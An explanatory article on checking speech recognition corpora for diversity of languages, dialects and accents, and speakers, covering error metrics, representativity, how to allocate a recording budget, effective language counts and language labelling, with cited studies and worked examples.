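# Diversity in speech datasets: checking the languages, the dialects and accents, and the speakers

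## What the three facets are and why a speech dataset is checked for them

A speech dataset, or speech corpus, is a collection of recordings of people speaking, usually with a written transcript of each recording. Engineers use them to build and test automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software that turns speech into text for dictation, captions and voice assistants. No corpus covers every language, dialect, accent and kind of speaker. Software built on a corpus tends to work worst for the people missing from it, and checking the corpus for diversity means finding out who they are.

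### What a corpus contains and how a recogniser learns from it

Most speech corpora pair short stretches of audio with transcripts and metadata, meaning facts about the speaker or the recording such as age, region and device. They otherwise vary a great deal, and the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes several that come up often. LibriSpeech has over 1,000 hours of volunteers reading English audiobooks. Switchboard has 240 hours of telephone conversations between strangers from the early 1990s. Common Voice, for which volunteers record themselves reading scripted sentences, had 33,150 hours in 133 languages when the book was written.

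One common type of recogniser takes in audio and produces text a letter (or a word fragment) at a time. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next letter, given the audio $X$ and the correct letters so far. The training program then computes a penalty,

$$-\log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, X),$$

where $y_i$ is the letter that really comes next in the human transcript. If the model gave that letter a probability close to 1, the penalty is close to zero. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the total penalty down, and repeats this over the whole corpus. Some other models train first on audio without transcripts, by guessing stretches that the program has masked, and need transcripts only for a smaller final stage. That saves on transcription, but the audio still has to come from somebody.

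The formula largely explains why unfamiliar speech causes trouble. The total penalty is a sum over the corpus, so a way of speaking that fills 1% of the recordings supplies very roughly 1% of the pressure to get it right. Its vowels may not match the sounds that the model has learned to link to particular letters. Its grammar can also be a problem because each prediction depends partly on the preceding text, so the model will treat a word order that never occurs in the transcripts as improbable, even when the audio is clear.

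Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a Dutch recogniser on about 430 hours of speech by native adults. It got 9.5% of words wrong when native adults read aloud and 41.6% when native children did, though the two sets of test recordings came from different corpora. A gap like this can also have causes other than an uneven corpus. Telephone codecs, which compress calls, degrade women's speech more than men's, according to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), and recruiting more speakers would not fix that.

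### Counting the errors

The percentages above are word error rates (WER). To compute one, a scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with the correct transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words substituted, $D$ the number deleted, $I$ the number inserted, and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a speaker says "she be working late on Fridays" and the output is "she working late on Friday nights". The output omits "be" (a deletion), has "Friday" for "Fridays" (a substitution) and adds "nights" (an insertion). With three errors and six words in the correct transcript, the WER is 50%. A WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no upper limit.

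Character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. The example has 9 character errors against 30 characters, counting spaces, so its CER is 30%. Researchers use CER for languages such as Chinese and Thai, which are written without spaces between words, and often when they compare many languages at once. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) shows why with pairs of acceptable spellings. In one pair, two correct transcripts of a Māori sentence differ in whether *rorohiko* ("computer") is written as one word or two. The WER between them is 40%, while the CER is 4.2%.

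They also asked 20 people per language to rate the output of four recognisers in English, Malayalam and Arabic. In all three languages, CER agreed with the human rankings slightly better than WER did (in English, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.70). But CER doesn't separate tone mistakes from other mistakes in tone languages, where pitch distinguishes one word from another, and *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) found that recognisers of Yoruba and Uneme did worst on tone. WER is a reasonable default for comparing speakers of one language that has clear word boundaries, and CER for comparing across languages. Either way, two scores are comparable only if the scorers treated capitals, punctuation and spaces identically, as *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) notes about its own results.

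### Words for ways of speaking

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, shaped by region, social group or first language. Texan English and French-accented Spanish are examples. Everybody has an accent, including people whose speech passes for neutral, but datasets don't always account for this. LibriSpeech is split into two parts, "clean" and "other". Its makers ran an existing recogniser over all the audio and put the speakers it transcribed with fewer errors in "clean", so that part has better recordings and accents closer to US English. Results on "clean" alone therefore partly reflect accent, although the name suggests only recording quality.

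A dialect differs in grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation. Some dialects belong to a region, like Australian English, and some to a social group, like African American English, in which "she be working late" means that she usually works late. The boundary between accent and dialect is loose, and *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) gives Texan English as an example of both. "Variety" is the neutral word for any form of a language, including the standard form, and is useful when the difference between accent and dialect doesn't matter.

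Code-switching is alternating between varieties, often between two languages and often inside one sentence, as in their example "quiero ir al mall next Tuesday".

Speech also differs in whether it is read or spontaneous. Read speech comes from a prompt that the speaker reads aloud, while speakers make up spontaneous speech as they talk. People articulate more carefully when they read, and recognisers do better on read speech. Jurafsky and Martin give rough word error rates from 2023–24 of 1.4% for clean audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, though the microphones and the number of people talking account for some of that gap. Read speech also captures less of a dialect. A speaker of African American English who reads out a sentence from Wikipedia contributes an accent, but none of the dialect's grammar and little of its vocabulary. A corpus of read speech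 can therefore have many speakers of a dialect but few examples of its grammar and vocabulary.

### The three facets

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, who were proposing a standard form for documenting speech datasets, split diversity into three distributions:

- **Languages:** how the recordings divide among languages.
- **Varieties:** how the recordings of any one language divide among its dialects and accents.
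- **Speakers:** how the speakers divide by demographic and socioeconomic factors, such as age, gender, nationality, education and income.

All three facets concern how much of the data each category makes up, because a long list of categories can hide very uneven shares. According to Jurafsky and Martin, OpenAI's recogniser Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, mostly English, with 118,000 hours spread over 96 other languages. Languages with little transcribed speech available are called "low-resource", though each study sets its own threshold in hours. Coverage has grown fast since Whisper, and *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes open-source recognition for more than 1,600 languages, but the number of languages covered doesn't show how much speech each one has.

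A corpus lacks diversity in varieties if, for example, it has speakers of "Standard English" but none of African American English. It can also lack diversity in speakers. Age groups may be so broad that nobody notices a shortage of young children, and in one review, only about 3% of the datasets included non-binary people.

A corpus can do well on one facet and badly on another, so a good result on one is no reason to assume the other two. FLEURS, a multilingual dataset, covers 102 languages evenly, with about 12 hours of speech in each. But every recording is of a native speaker reading a sentence from English Wikipedia or a translation of one, which leaves little room for dialect. AISHELL-1 has 170 hours of Mandarin, but it was read mainly by people from northern China.

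A checker compares each group's share of the corpus with its share of a reference population, usually the people who will use the software, because equal shares are not always the right target. Each facet can look fine on its own while a combination is missing, so the checker also has to look at cells, which are single combinations of categories, such as women over 60 who speak one dialect.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues add that diversity goes beyond the three facets, and mention specialised vocabulary, where speakers live, and political alignment. Background noise also overlaps with the facets, because it can be related to income. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that speakers of low socioeconomic status in one widely used test set are more likely to have noisy recordings or old equipment.

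### Cases that sit between facets

Several groups that speech recognisers often serve badly could go under more than one heading. A workable rule is to put forms of speech shared by a community under varieties, and facts about a person's body or circumstances under speakers.

| Case | Counted under | Also involves |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | Varieties | Race |
| Second-language accents | Varieties | First language; proficiency in the second |
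| Children's speech | Speakers (age) | Pronunciation and grammar still developing |
| Speech impairments | Speakers (health) | Pronunciation that a group may share |
| Code-switching | Varieties | The count of hours per language |

The rule matters most for African American English, because race is easily mistaken for a proxy for dialect. Not all Black Americans speak it, and those who do speak it to different degrees and in different regional forms. Herron and colleagues cite a 2020 study, led by Allison Koenecke, of recognition errors among Black and white Americans. It found a gap overall, but Black speakers from Rochester, New York, had error rates comparable to those of white speakers. Researchers can't explain that difference with a corpus whose metadata records race but not variety.

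Children are a clearer case, though not a pure one. Their voices are higher than adults' because their speech organs are smaller, which is a physiological difference, but Patel and colleagues also list language development as a source of variation, and in that respect a six-year-old has something in common with an adult learner. The literature is inconsistent about impairments. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues group impaired speech with accents and dialects in their definitions, but include health among the speaker factors when they describe the facets. Many deaf people say they have a "deaf accent".

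Code-switching is the hardest case to classify. The same paper defines it as a kind of variety, which fits because bilingual communities share it as a way of talking. But a sentence in two languages also has to be included in the count of hours for each language, and a collector who files it under the main language will undercount the other. The line between a language and a variety also depends on who draws it. *Omnilingual ASR* lists two forms of Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps, as separate languages and names them after the valleys where people speak them. Another corpus could reasonably list Ladin once and treat the valley forms as dialects. Either convention works as long as the checker picks one and states it.

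### What goes wrong for people

Lin and colleagues divide the harms of biased speech technology into two kinds. Allocative harms affect what people get, and include worse service, lost opportunities such as a job, financial loss and physical danger. Representational harms affect how a group is portrayed and its standing, as when a product treats one way of speaking as normal and the rest as defective.

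The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed with US state and federal agencies, alleges allocative harm to D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the software company Intuit. Intuit used software that transcribed its staff's calls with customers to score how closely they followed a script. According to the complaint, the software missed some of D.K.'s words and marked her as straying from the script when she hadn't. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to text chat. In 2024 she applied for promotion, had to do an automated video interview on HireVue's platform, and was turned down with the advice to "practice active listening".

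Both companies reject these allegations. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment, and Intuit called the complaint entirely without merit. If HireVue is right, the interview is a poor example of harm from speech recognition. The script score is a better example because it came from Intuit's own system and HireVue's denial doesn't apply to it.

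The best evidence of representational harm is what speakers report, because error rates don't measure it. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented varieties of English in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson, and 53.5% reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion when using voice technology. One participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Another, on the Gulf Coast, described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. The participants were volunteers, recruited partly through flyers and word of mouth, and there was no comparison group, so the percentages don't generalize to whole communities.

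About half of the participants (49.8%) said they stop using the technology when it fails to recognise them, and large majorities at the three sites that asked said they slow down or speak louder. A company that collects its training data from its own users will therefore get fewer recordings of these speakers, and the recordings it does get will be of people speaking more slowly or loudly than they normally do.

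## Deciding whom the corpus should represent and how to divide the recording budget

A corpus is representative only of a particular group of people, so a collector has to name that group before recruiting anyone. Dataset makers sometimes skip this step. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) read 108 papers that introduced datasets at a 2021 machine learning conference and found ten that called their data representative without justification.

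They also point out that the word has two different meanings. It can mean reflection, where each group appears at its true share of the population, or coverage, where the sample includes a useful amount of every group whatever its share. Of the 108 papers, the word meant coverage in 66 and reflection in 15. When groups differ a lot in size, one corpus can't do both.

### Candidates for the reference population

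The broadest population a corpus can represent is everyone who speaks the language. This choice suits an archive, or a public corpus whose later uses nobody can predict. A census often provides the population figures for age and region.

Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2023), in *Considerations for Ethical Speech Recognition Datasets*, argue that a corpus should represent the people who will use the technology, matching their gender, age, dialect, accent and speaking style, as well as the rooms and devices they record with. This is usually the best choice for a product, but it's risky to count only current customers as users. That undercounts the people the product serves badly, since many of them, like those in Liang and Wassink's survey, will have given up on it. It is better to represent everyone who would use the product if it worked for them.

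A collector can also prioritise the speakers whom existing recognisers transcribe least accurately. This makes sense for a corpus that supplements existing data to fix a recogniser's weaknesses, but someone has to measure the errors first, and the speakers to prioritise change as the recogniser improves.

### Why test data needs a different split

A test set should measure how often the recogniser makes errors for each group, and the number of speakers needed for that depends little on how common the group is. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 14 accents of English nearly equal space in a test-only corpus, with 10 to 16 speakers and roughly 8 to 11 hours each. Averaged over 12 recognisers, the word error rate was 6.2% for Australian speakers and 14.8% for Singaporean speakers.

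Anyone who wants one figure for a particular population can weight the results afterwards. If 90% of the words come from Australians and 10% from Singaporeans, the overall WER is 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.1 × 14.8, or about 7.1%. Weighting can't make up for recording too few speakers, because one Singaporean speaker doesn't give a reliable estimate for Singapore.

Training data is more complicated because recordings of one group can improve recognition of another. A recogniser learns something about Scottish English from Irish speakers, but how much it learns has to be measured.

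### Three ways to divide 1,000 speakers

Suppose the budget covers 1,000 speakers of a language with five varieties, A to E, and only 2% of the population speaks E. Proportional allocation divides the 1,000 places according to each variety's share of the population. Equal allocation gives each variety the same number of speakers. Minimum-quota allocation guarantees each variety a minimum number, here 100 speakers, and divides the remaining 500 places in proportion to population.

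| Variety | Population share | Proportional | Equal | Minimum quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 500 | 200 | 350 |
| B | 25% | 250 | 200 | 225 |
| C | 15% | 150 | 200 | 175 |
| D | 8% | 80 | 200 | 140 |
| E | 2% | 20 | 200 | 110 |

The representation ratio puts such splits on one scale:

$$R_g = \frac{\text{group } g\text{'s share of the corpus}}{\text{group } g\text{'s share of the reference population}}$$

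Under proportional allocation, every variety has a ratio of 1, including E (0.02 / 0.02). Under equal allocation, E's ratio is 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 and A's is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. Under the minimum quota, E's ratio is 5.5 and A's is 0.7. A checker also needs the head count, because a variety with a ratio of 1 can still have very few speakers, as E would with two in a corpus of 100.

Equal allocation has its own problem because it depends on where someone drew the boundaries between varieties. If a linguist splits A into two varieties, A's speakers go from a fifth of the corpus to a third. Proportional allocation would leave their share unchanged.

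Real collections often mix the rules. SpeechDat-II is a set of telephone speech corpora. For the German fixed-network part, BAS, a speech archive in Munich, followed a specification that called for equal numbers of men and women (within five percentage points), at least 20% of speakers in each of three age classes, and speakers from 11 regions in proportion to population.

### What the best split depends on

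Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, worked out an optimal split under a simple model of error. They assume that the error for group $g$ is roughly

$$\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the amount of data from the group and $n$ is the total. The first term falls as the group's own data grows, the second falls as anyone's data grows, and the third never goes away. If $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population, the split that minimises average error over the whole population gives each group a share proportional to

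$$(\gamma_g\, \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

If all five varieties have the same $\sigma_g$, this is proportional allocation when $p$ is close to zero and approaches equal allocation as $p$ grows. With $p = 0.5$, E should get 47 of the 1,000 speakers. If $\sigma_g$ is twice as large for E, meaning that E depends more on its own data, it should get about 110. So even a collector who cares only about the average should usually give a small group more than its population share. One who cares about the worst-served group may want to give small groups even more.

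These numbers are illustrative. Rolf and colleagues fitted the model to images, book reviews and tables of personal data, not to speech, and $p$ ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. They also used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the split for a larger collection. On average, the worse-off group did better under that split than under a proportional or equal one, and overall error did not rise. But for the largest collection, the recommended share for one group ran from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. A pilot is worth doing, but the exact split it produces is not very reliable.

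Irish has three main dialects and no spoken standard. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained a recogniser on 143.5 hours of speech with near-equal amounts of each dialect. The word error rate (WER) still differed by dialect: 26.3% for Ulster speakers, 23.7% for Connacht and 20.0% for Munster.

They then removed one dialect at a time. Without Ulster recordings, the WER for Ulster speakers rose to 46.1%, and without Munster recordings, the WER for Munster speakers rose to 35.8%. Removing Connacht recordings raised the WER for Connacht speakers much less, to 30.5%. Each removal also shrank the corpus by about a third, but the smaller size can't explain much of the Ulster result, since removing Ulster recordings raised the WER for Munster speakers by only 2.8 points. In another test, adding 30 hours of Munster speech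 to a smaller corpus helped Connacht speakers slightly more than adding 30 hours of Connacht speech did (a WER of 28.2% against 28.8%).

In the formula, Ulster and Munster have a high $\sigma_g$ and Connacht has a low one. The team decided to concentrate on Ulster in its next collection, and possibly on Munster after that. An equal split is a reasonable starting point when nobody has error figures, but it doesn't produce equal errors.

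Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found similar variation in images and text. Their chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning data included no older patients or only older patients, while a skin-lesion model did almost 10% worse on images from a source it hadn't trained on. They attribute these different results to how far apart the two groups already are in the model's internal representations. If that holds for speech, a collector could measure this distance before recording anything.

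Engineers can also change the proportions after recording, by drawing some groups' recordings more often during training. In *Dolphin-CN-Dialect*, Meng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) drew each Chinese dialect dataset with probability proportional to $n_i^{\alpha}$, where $n_i$ is its size. Setting $\alpha = 1$ keeps the original proportions and $\alpha = 0$ makes them equal, so they chose a value in between. Their recogniser's CER was a relative 16.3% lower than its predecessor's, though performance on standard Mandarin was about 0.2% worse. They had also changed other things, including how the model divides text into units, so the improvement can't all be due to sampling. Resampling also doesn't add any new speakers to the corpus.

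### More speakers, more hours or more accents

A budget also has to cover how long each person talks. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, varied the number of speakers, the time per speaker and the number of accents separately, and measured errors on accents that were absent from the training data ("zero-shot" refers to this absence). They started from a model pre-trained on many languages and trained it further on small amounts of transcribed speech:

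- In English, they trained on American speakers and tested on people whose first languages were Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese.
- In Spanish, they trained on Mexican speakers and tested on four regional accents of Spain.
- In Mandarin, they trained on speakers from Anhui province and tested on speakers from seven other provinces.

When they held total hours fixed and spread them over more people, the CER fell in all three languages:

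| Language | Total training speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

The large Mandarin drop comes from a very small corpus. With at least five hours of Mandarin, adding speakers lowered the CER only from 23.1% to 21.3%. The English and Spanish gains also began to level off within the range tested.

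More time per speaker also helped, though less reliably. Ten Mandarin speakers with 10 minutes each gave better results than five with 30 minutes each, even though they supplied 50 minutes less speech in total. The most extreme test used up to 40 hours of training data from a single American. As the hours increased, the error rate kept falling on American speech but stayed at around 20% on non-native speech.

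One experiment on accent diversity kept the number of speakers and hours constant and swapped in speakers with other accents one at a time, up to five accents in all. The English corpus had 20 speakers with an hour each, so at its most diverse it had 16 Americans and one speaker each from Ireland, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. As accents were added, the character error rate in English and Spanish fell a little at first and then rose, while in Mandarin there was no benefit.

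This result weakens the case for seeking accent diversity for its own sake, at least in a small corpus, because a handful of extra accents did not make the recogniser generally better at accents missing from its training data. The test was weak, though, because each new accent had only one speaker, and the accents added to the English corpus were all native while the test speakers were all non-native. It also doesn't show whether adding speakers of an accent helps other people with that accent. The Irish results suggest that it often helps them a lot. The reason to record Ulster speakers is therefore that they will use the software, whether or not their speech improves recognition for anyone else.

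Other studies support the finding about speaker numbers. In *More Speaking or More Speakers?*, Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) trained a recogniser on ten hours of transcribed English audiobooks and about 100 hours of untranscribed ones, which it transcribed itself. Raising the number of speakers in the transcribed part from 24 to 120 cut the WER from 28.3% to 23.2%, but 251 speakers barely improved on that (23.0%). The gain was smaller with a model pre-trained by masking. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports a similar plateau with synthetic children's voices. With the number of utterances fixed, the WER on a different corpus was 22.6% with five voices and 20.8% with 40, and 80 voices were no better than 40.

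For a small new corpus, the next hour of recording should usually go to people who haven't recorded yet, starting with speakers of varieties that have high error rates and gain little from neighbouring varieties' data. Once adding speakers of a variety brings little further improvement, it makes sense to spend money on longer sessions. This may make sense sooner if recruiting is expensive, since these experiments held the number of hours fixed but not the cost.

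### Whether every dataset should be balanced

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues reviewed 220 speech datasets and found that fewer than 10% were balanced by gender and age. But they warn against requiring balance in every dataset, because this would most burden researchers who record minority languages, where each hour of speech takes a lot of time and labour to collect. If most fluent speakers of an endangered language are over 60, a rule requiring equal age groups would force collectors to throw away recordings or publish nothing. Lonergan and colleagues add that when data is scarce, pooling all of it may produce the best recogniser, whether or not the pool is balanced.

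One option is to seek balance across a collection of datasets. Meng and colleagues did something like this when they combined public Mandarin corpora with in-house recordings that include 22 Chinese dialects. This works only if the datasets have different gaps, since combining ten corpora that all lack children's speech doesn't add any.

Another is to ask for balance in the test set, which is much cheaper. The Irish team's evaluation set is only 2.5 hours long and has equal amounts of each dialect, and of men and women within each dialect. It seems fair to ask this even of a small project, although a test set can only reveal a gap, and the project still needs recordings to close it. Balancing several things at once is also hard. Beck and colleagues kept their 14 accents nearly equal, but nine of their ten British speakers were women, as were nine of the ten speakers of African American English.

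## Checking the distribution of languages

Languages are usually easier to check than dialects, accents or speakers, because almost every multilingual corpus organizes its recordings by language. But publishers tend to advertise the number of languages, which can be misleading.

### Why a count of languages misleads

Common Voice, a corpus recorded by volunteers, had 31,841 hours of speech in 129 languages at version 18, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice 18 dataset release*. By version 23, in September 2025, it had 35,921 hours in 286 languages. The number of languages more than doubled while the hours grew by only 13%, so the average per language fell by about half, from 247 hours to 126. This is no fault of the project, since new languages have to start small. But someone who saw only the language counts could easily think the corpus had doubled in size.

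The average amount of data per language can also hide large differences between languages. The English recordings in Common Voice (2026) take up 87.84 GB. Mozilla Data Collective, which distributes the corpus, lists 7.57 MB for Zulu in the previous version. The English files are about 11,600 times as large, but English and Zulu each count as one language.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 hours in ten languages, with 910 hours in one language and 10 hours in each of the other nine. The count is ten, but the corpus is close to having one language. An "effective number of languages" expresses this. It is the number of equally large languages that would be as diverse as the real, uneven mix, and ecologists use the same idea for species. Two versions are common. If $p_i$ is the share of the hours in language $i$, they are

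$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The first formula uses $\sum p_i^2$, the probability that two randomly chosen hours are in the same language. In the example, this is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.829, so the effective number is 1/0.829, or about 1.2. The second uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the language of a randomly chosen hour is. The large language contributes 0.086 and the nine small ones contribute 0.414 together, so the entropy is 0.500 and the effective number is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

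The first version depends almost entirely on the largest languages. The nine small languages contribute only about 0.1% of the sum of squares but 83% of the entropy. The second version is therefore better for checking whether small languages are present, and the first for checking whether one language dominates. Both reach ten only when all ten languages have equal hours.

| Corpus | Count | 1/Σp² | Exponential of entropy |
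|---|---|---|---|
| One language with 910 hours, nine with 10 hours | 10 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| The same, with ten more 10-hour languages | 20 | 1.46 | 2.63 |
| The first corpus without half of the large language's recordings | 10 | 1.43 | 2.25 |
| Ten languages with 100 hours each | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The third row shows a weakness in both measures. Deleting 455 hours of the large language makes the corpus look more diverse, even though the small languages have no more speech than before. An effective number is therefore useful only alongside the hours it was calculated from.

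The effective number also ignores how many people speak each language. In an early release, the top five languages by hours were English, Kinyarwanda, German, Catalan and Esperanto, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Common Voice adds 16 new languages and 4600 new hours*. Esperanto is a constructed language with very few native speakers, but the effective number would have been the same if its hours had been in Hindi instead. To account for the number of speakers, a checker can calculate the representation ratio for each language, with the intended users as the reference population.

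### How to identify a language

These figures mean little if the language labels are wrong or differ between corpora. Most multilingual corpora use ISO 639-3, an international standard that gives each language a three-letter code. It has more than 7,000 codes, including about 150 for signed languages. *Omnilingual ASR*, the paper on Meta's multilingual recogniser, explains several complications.

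Sixty-three of the codes are for "macrolanguages", groups of related languages. The code for Malay, msa, covers 36 other codes, including those for Indonesian and Minangkabau. The Meta team avoided such codes where it could. Using them can change the results a great deal. If the 910 hours in the example were labelled "msa", and half turned out to be Indonesian and half another language in the group, relabelling them would double the first effective number from 1.2 to 2.4 without any new recordings. Before comparing two corpora, a checker should convert their language labels to the same level of detail.

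ISO codes can also be too broad, when speakers distinguish forms of a language that share one code. Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages and dialects, has finer codes. The Meta team used Glottolog codes to separate two forms of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, that Common Voice also separates.

A language label for speech recognition also needs the script, because the output is text. Meta labels Mandarin cmn_Hans in simplified characters and cmn_Hant in traditional ones. Its label for one form of Romansh, roh_Latn_suts1235, combines the language, the Latin script and the Glottolog code. A language with no established writing system can't go into a speech recognition corpus. The reference site ScriptSource has too little information about scripts for 2,586 languages.

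In its spontaneous-speech datasets, Common Voice now tags transcripts that contain an unexpected script, such as Latin letters in Kabardian (Common Voice, *Release live*, 2025). This check is easy to automate, but it won't catch confusion between two languages that use the same script.

The labels affect accuracy too, because a user can tell Meta's recogniser which language and script to expect. On Common Voice recordings, one version had a character error rate of 11.8% without that information and 7.9% with it. Most of the improvement came from recordings that the model would otherwise transcribe in the wrong language or script.

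### Mislabelled languages

The Meta team looked for mislabelled recordings in the speech it had commissioned by sending samples from one contractor to another. Proficient speakers of each language received one to five recordings and up to ten transcripts, and said whether these were acceptable examples of their language. The team checked 206 languages and found wrong language codes in 20 of them. Arabic and Fula, which both cover many related varieties, were especially difficult.

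A language may have several names, so a collector who can't find one of them in the ISO list may invent a code for a language that already has one. The corpus then counts that language twice. People also confuse spoken languages with signed ones that have similar names, such as Hausa (hau) and Hausa Sign Language (hsl). The error is worse when recordings labelled as a small language are really in a larger neighbouring one, because the small language may then have no data at all.

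The 10% figure shouldn't be applied to other datasets, and the team warns against generalising from such small samples even to whole datasets within its own corpus. If a quarter of a language's recordings had the wrong label, five chosen at random would still all be correctly labelled about 24% of the time. But the check takes a speaker of the language only a few minutes, and it seems worth doing for every language in a corpus.

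### How accuracy depends on the amount of data

*Omnilingual ASR* also has some of the broadest evidence on how many hours a language needs. The team divided its languages by the amount of transcribed training speech and tested each group. These are the results for its largest model in November 2025:

| Transcribed training speech | Languages | Mean CER | Languages with CER under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
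| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | Under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

Nearly every language with more than about 10 hours of data passes the 10% threshold, but about two thirds of those with less fail. Meta released more accurate versions in December 2025, according to the *Omnilingual ASR Modeling Library*, so the current figures are probably somewhat better.

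Meta's headline figure, that 78% of languages have a CER below 10%, covers the 1,570 languages that the team could place in one of 14 groups of related or similar languages. The rows above add up to 1,272 of 1,676 languages, or 76%. The difference is small, but it's another reason to check which languages a percentage includes.

The table also doesn't prove that 10 hours is enough. Much of the language coverage comes from MMS-lab, a corpus of mostly religious readings with high-quality recordings but only a few speakers per language. Many of the 881 languages in the middle row probably did well partly because their test recordings resembled their training recordings.

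One experiment gives an idea of this effect's size. The team trained a smaller model on MMS-lab alone and tested it on FLEURS, the corpus of read Wikipedia sentences. Its CER was 35.7%, even though the training data included all the languages in the test. A model trained on all the main corpora, including FLEURS, had a CER of 12.0%. The first model also trained on far fewer hours, so the kind of recording doesn't explain the whole gap.

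Languages with similar amounts of data can also have very different error rates. The largest model had a CER of 1.3% on Puno Quechua, a Peruvian language with 9.9 hours of training speech, and 38.9% on Eloyi, a Nigerian language with 7.6 hours. A checker can use hours of training speech to predict which languages are likely to have problems, but has to test the languages to find out which ones do.

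A CER under 10% is also a fairly generous standard. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), the best system had an average CER of 9.8% but a WER of 34.4%. About one word in three was wrong, which would make the text tiring to correct.

Some models keep improving with well over 50 hours of speech. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different amounts of speech in six languages. For MMS, an older multilingual model from Meta, increasing the speech from 150 to 450 hours lowered the CER by only 0.7 percentage points. For Phi-4, which is built on a large language model, increasing it to 300 hours lowered the CER by about 4.4 points on average in five languages but raised it by 5 points in Swahili. The paper recommends 150 to 200 hours as a first target for models like MMS.

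"Low-resource" is a poor substitute for a number of hours because papers define it differently. In *Omnilingual ASR*, it means less than 10 hours. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024), which grouped the languages in OpenAI's Whisper training data, uses it for 10 to 100 hours and calls anything less "extremely low-resource". A language with 30 hours is therefore mid-resource in the first paper and low-resource in the second. It is clearer to report how many languages have at least 10, 50 and 150 hours. In the ten-language example, those figures would be ten, one and one.

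The number of languages a recogniser "supports" can be even less informative. Meta's system can attempt a language it was never trained on if given a few transcribed recordings. The Decoder's *Meta's Omnilingual ASR brings speech recognition to 1,600 languages* reports that this could in theory extend the system to more than 5,400 languages. In a test on 32 languages left out of training, the average CER was 14.4% with ten examples per recording. That is impressive for so little data, and better than the average for the low-resource languages in the table, though the 32 included some widely recorded languages such as German.

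### Sampling small languages more often

Engineers usually apply to languages the same sampling rule that Meng and colleagues used for Chinese dialects. They draw each language with probability

$$p_l \propto \left(\frac{n_l}{N}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $n_l$ is the number of hours in language $l$ and $N$ is the total number of hours. The exponent β is the α of the dialect example, so 1 keeps the original proportions and 0 makes the shares equal.

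In the ten-language example with β = 0.5, the large language has a weight of √0.91 ≈ 0.954 and each small one has a weight of √0.01 = 0.1. The weights add up to 1.854, so the large language's share of training samples is 0.954 / 1.854, or about 51%.

| β | Large language's share | Each small language's share | Hours drawn from each small language per 1,000 hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1% | 10 |
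| 0.5 | 51% | 5.4% | 54 |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 100 |

Each small language still has only 10 hours of recordings, so drawing 54 hours from them means using each recording about 5.4 times. If five people made those recordings, the model trains more often on the same five people saying the same sentences. This gives it more training in linking their speech to text, but no examples of how anyone else speaks the language.

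For some languages, a dataset may include only one speaker. The Finnish training set in *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021), a study of small Common Voice languages, was 29 minutes of speech from a single speaker. The Luganda training set was about an hour and a half, also from one speaker.

Sampling can also make a corpus look more diverse than it is. With β = 0.5, calculating the effective number of languages from the training samples would raise it from 1.2 to 3.4 for the first version, so the calculation should use the hours of distinct recordings.

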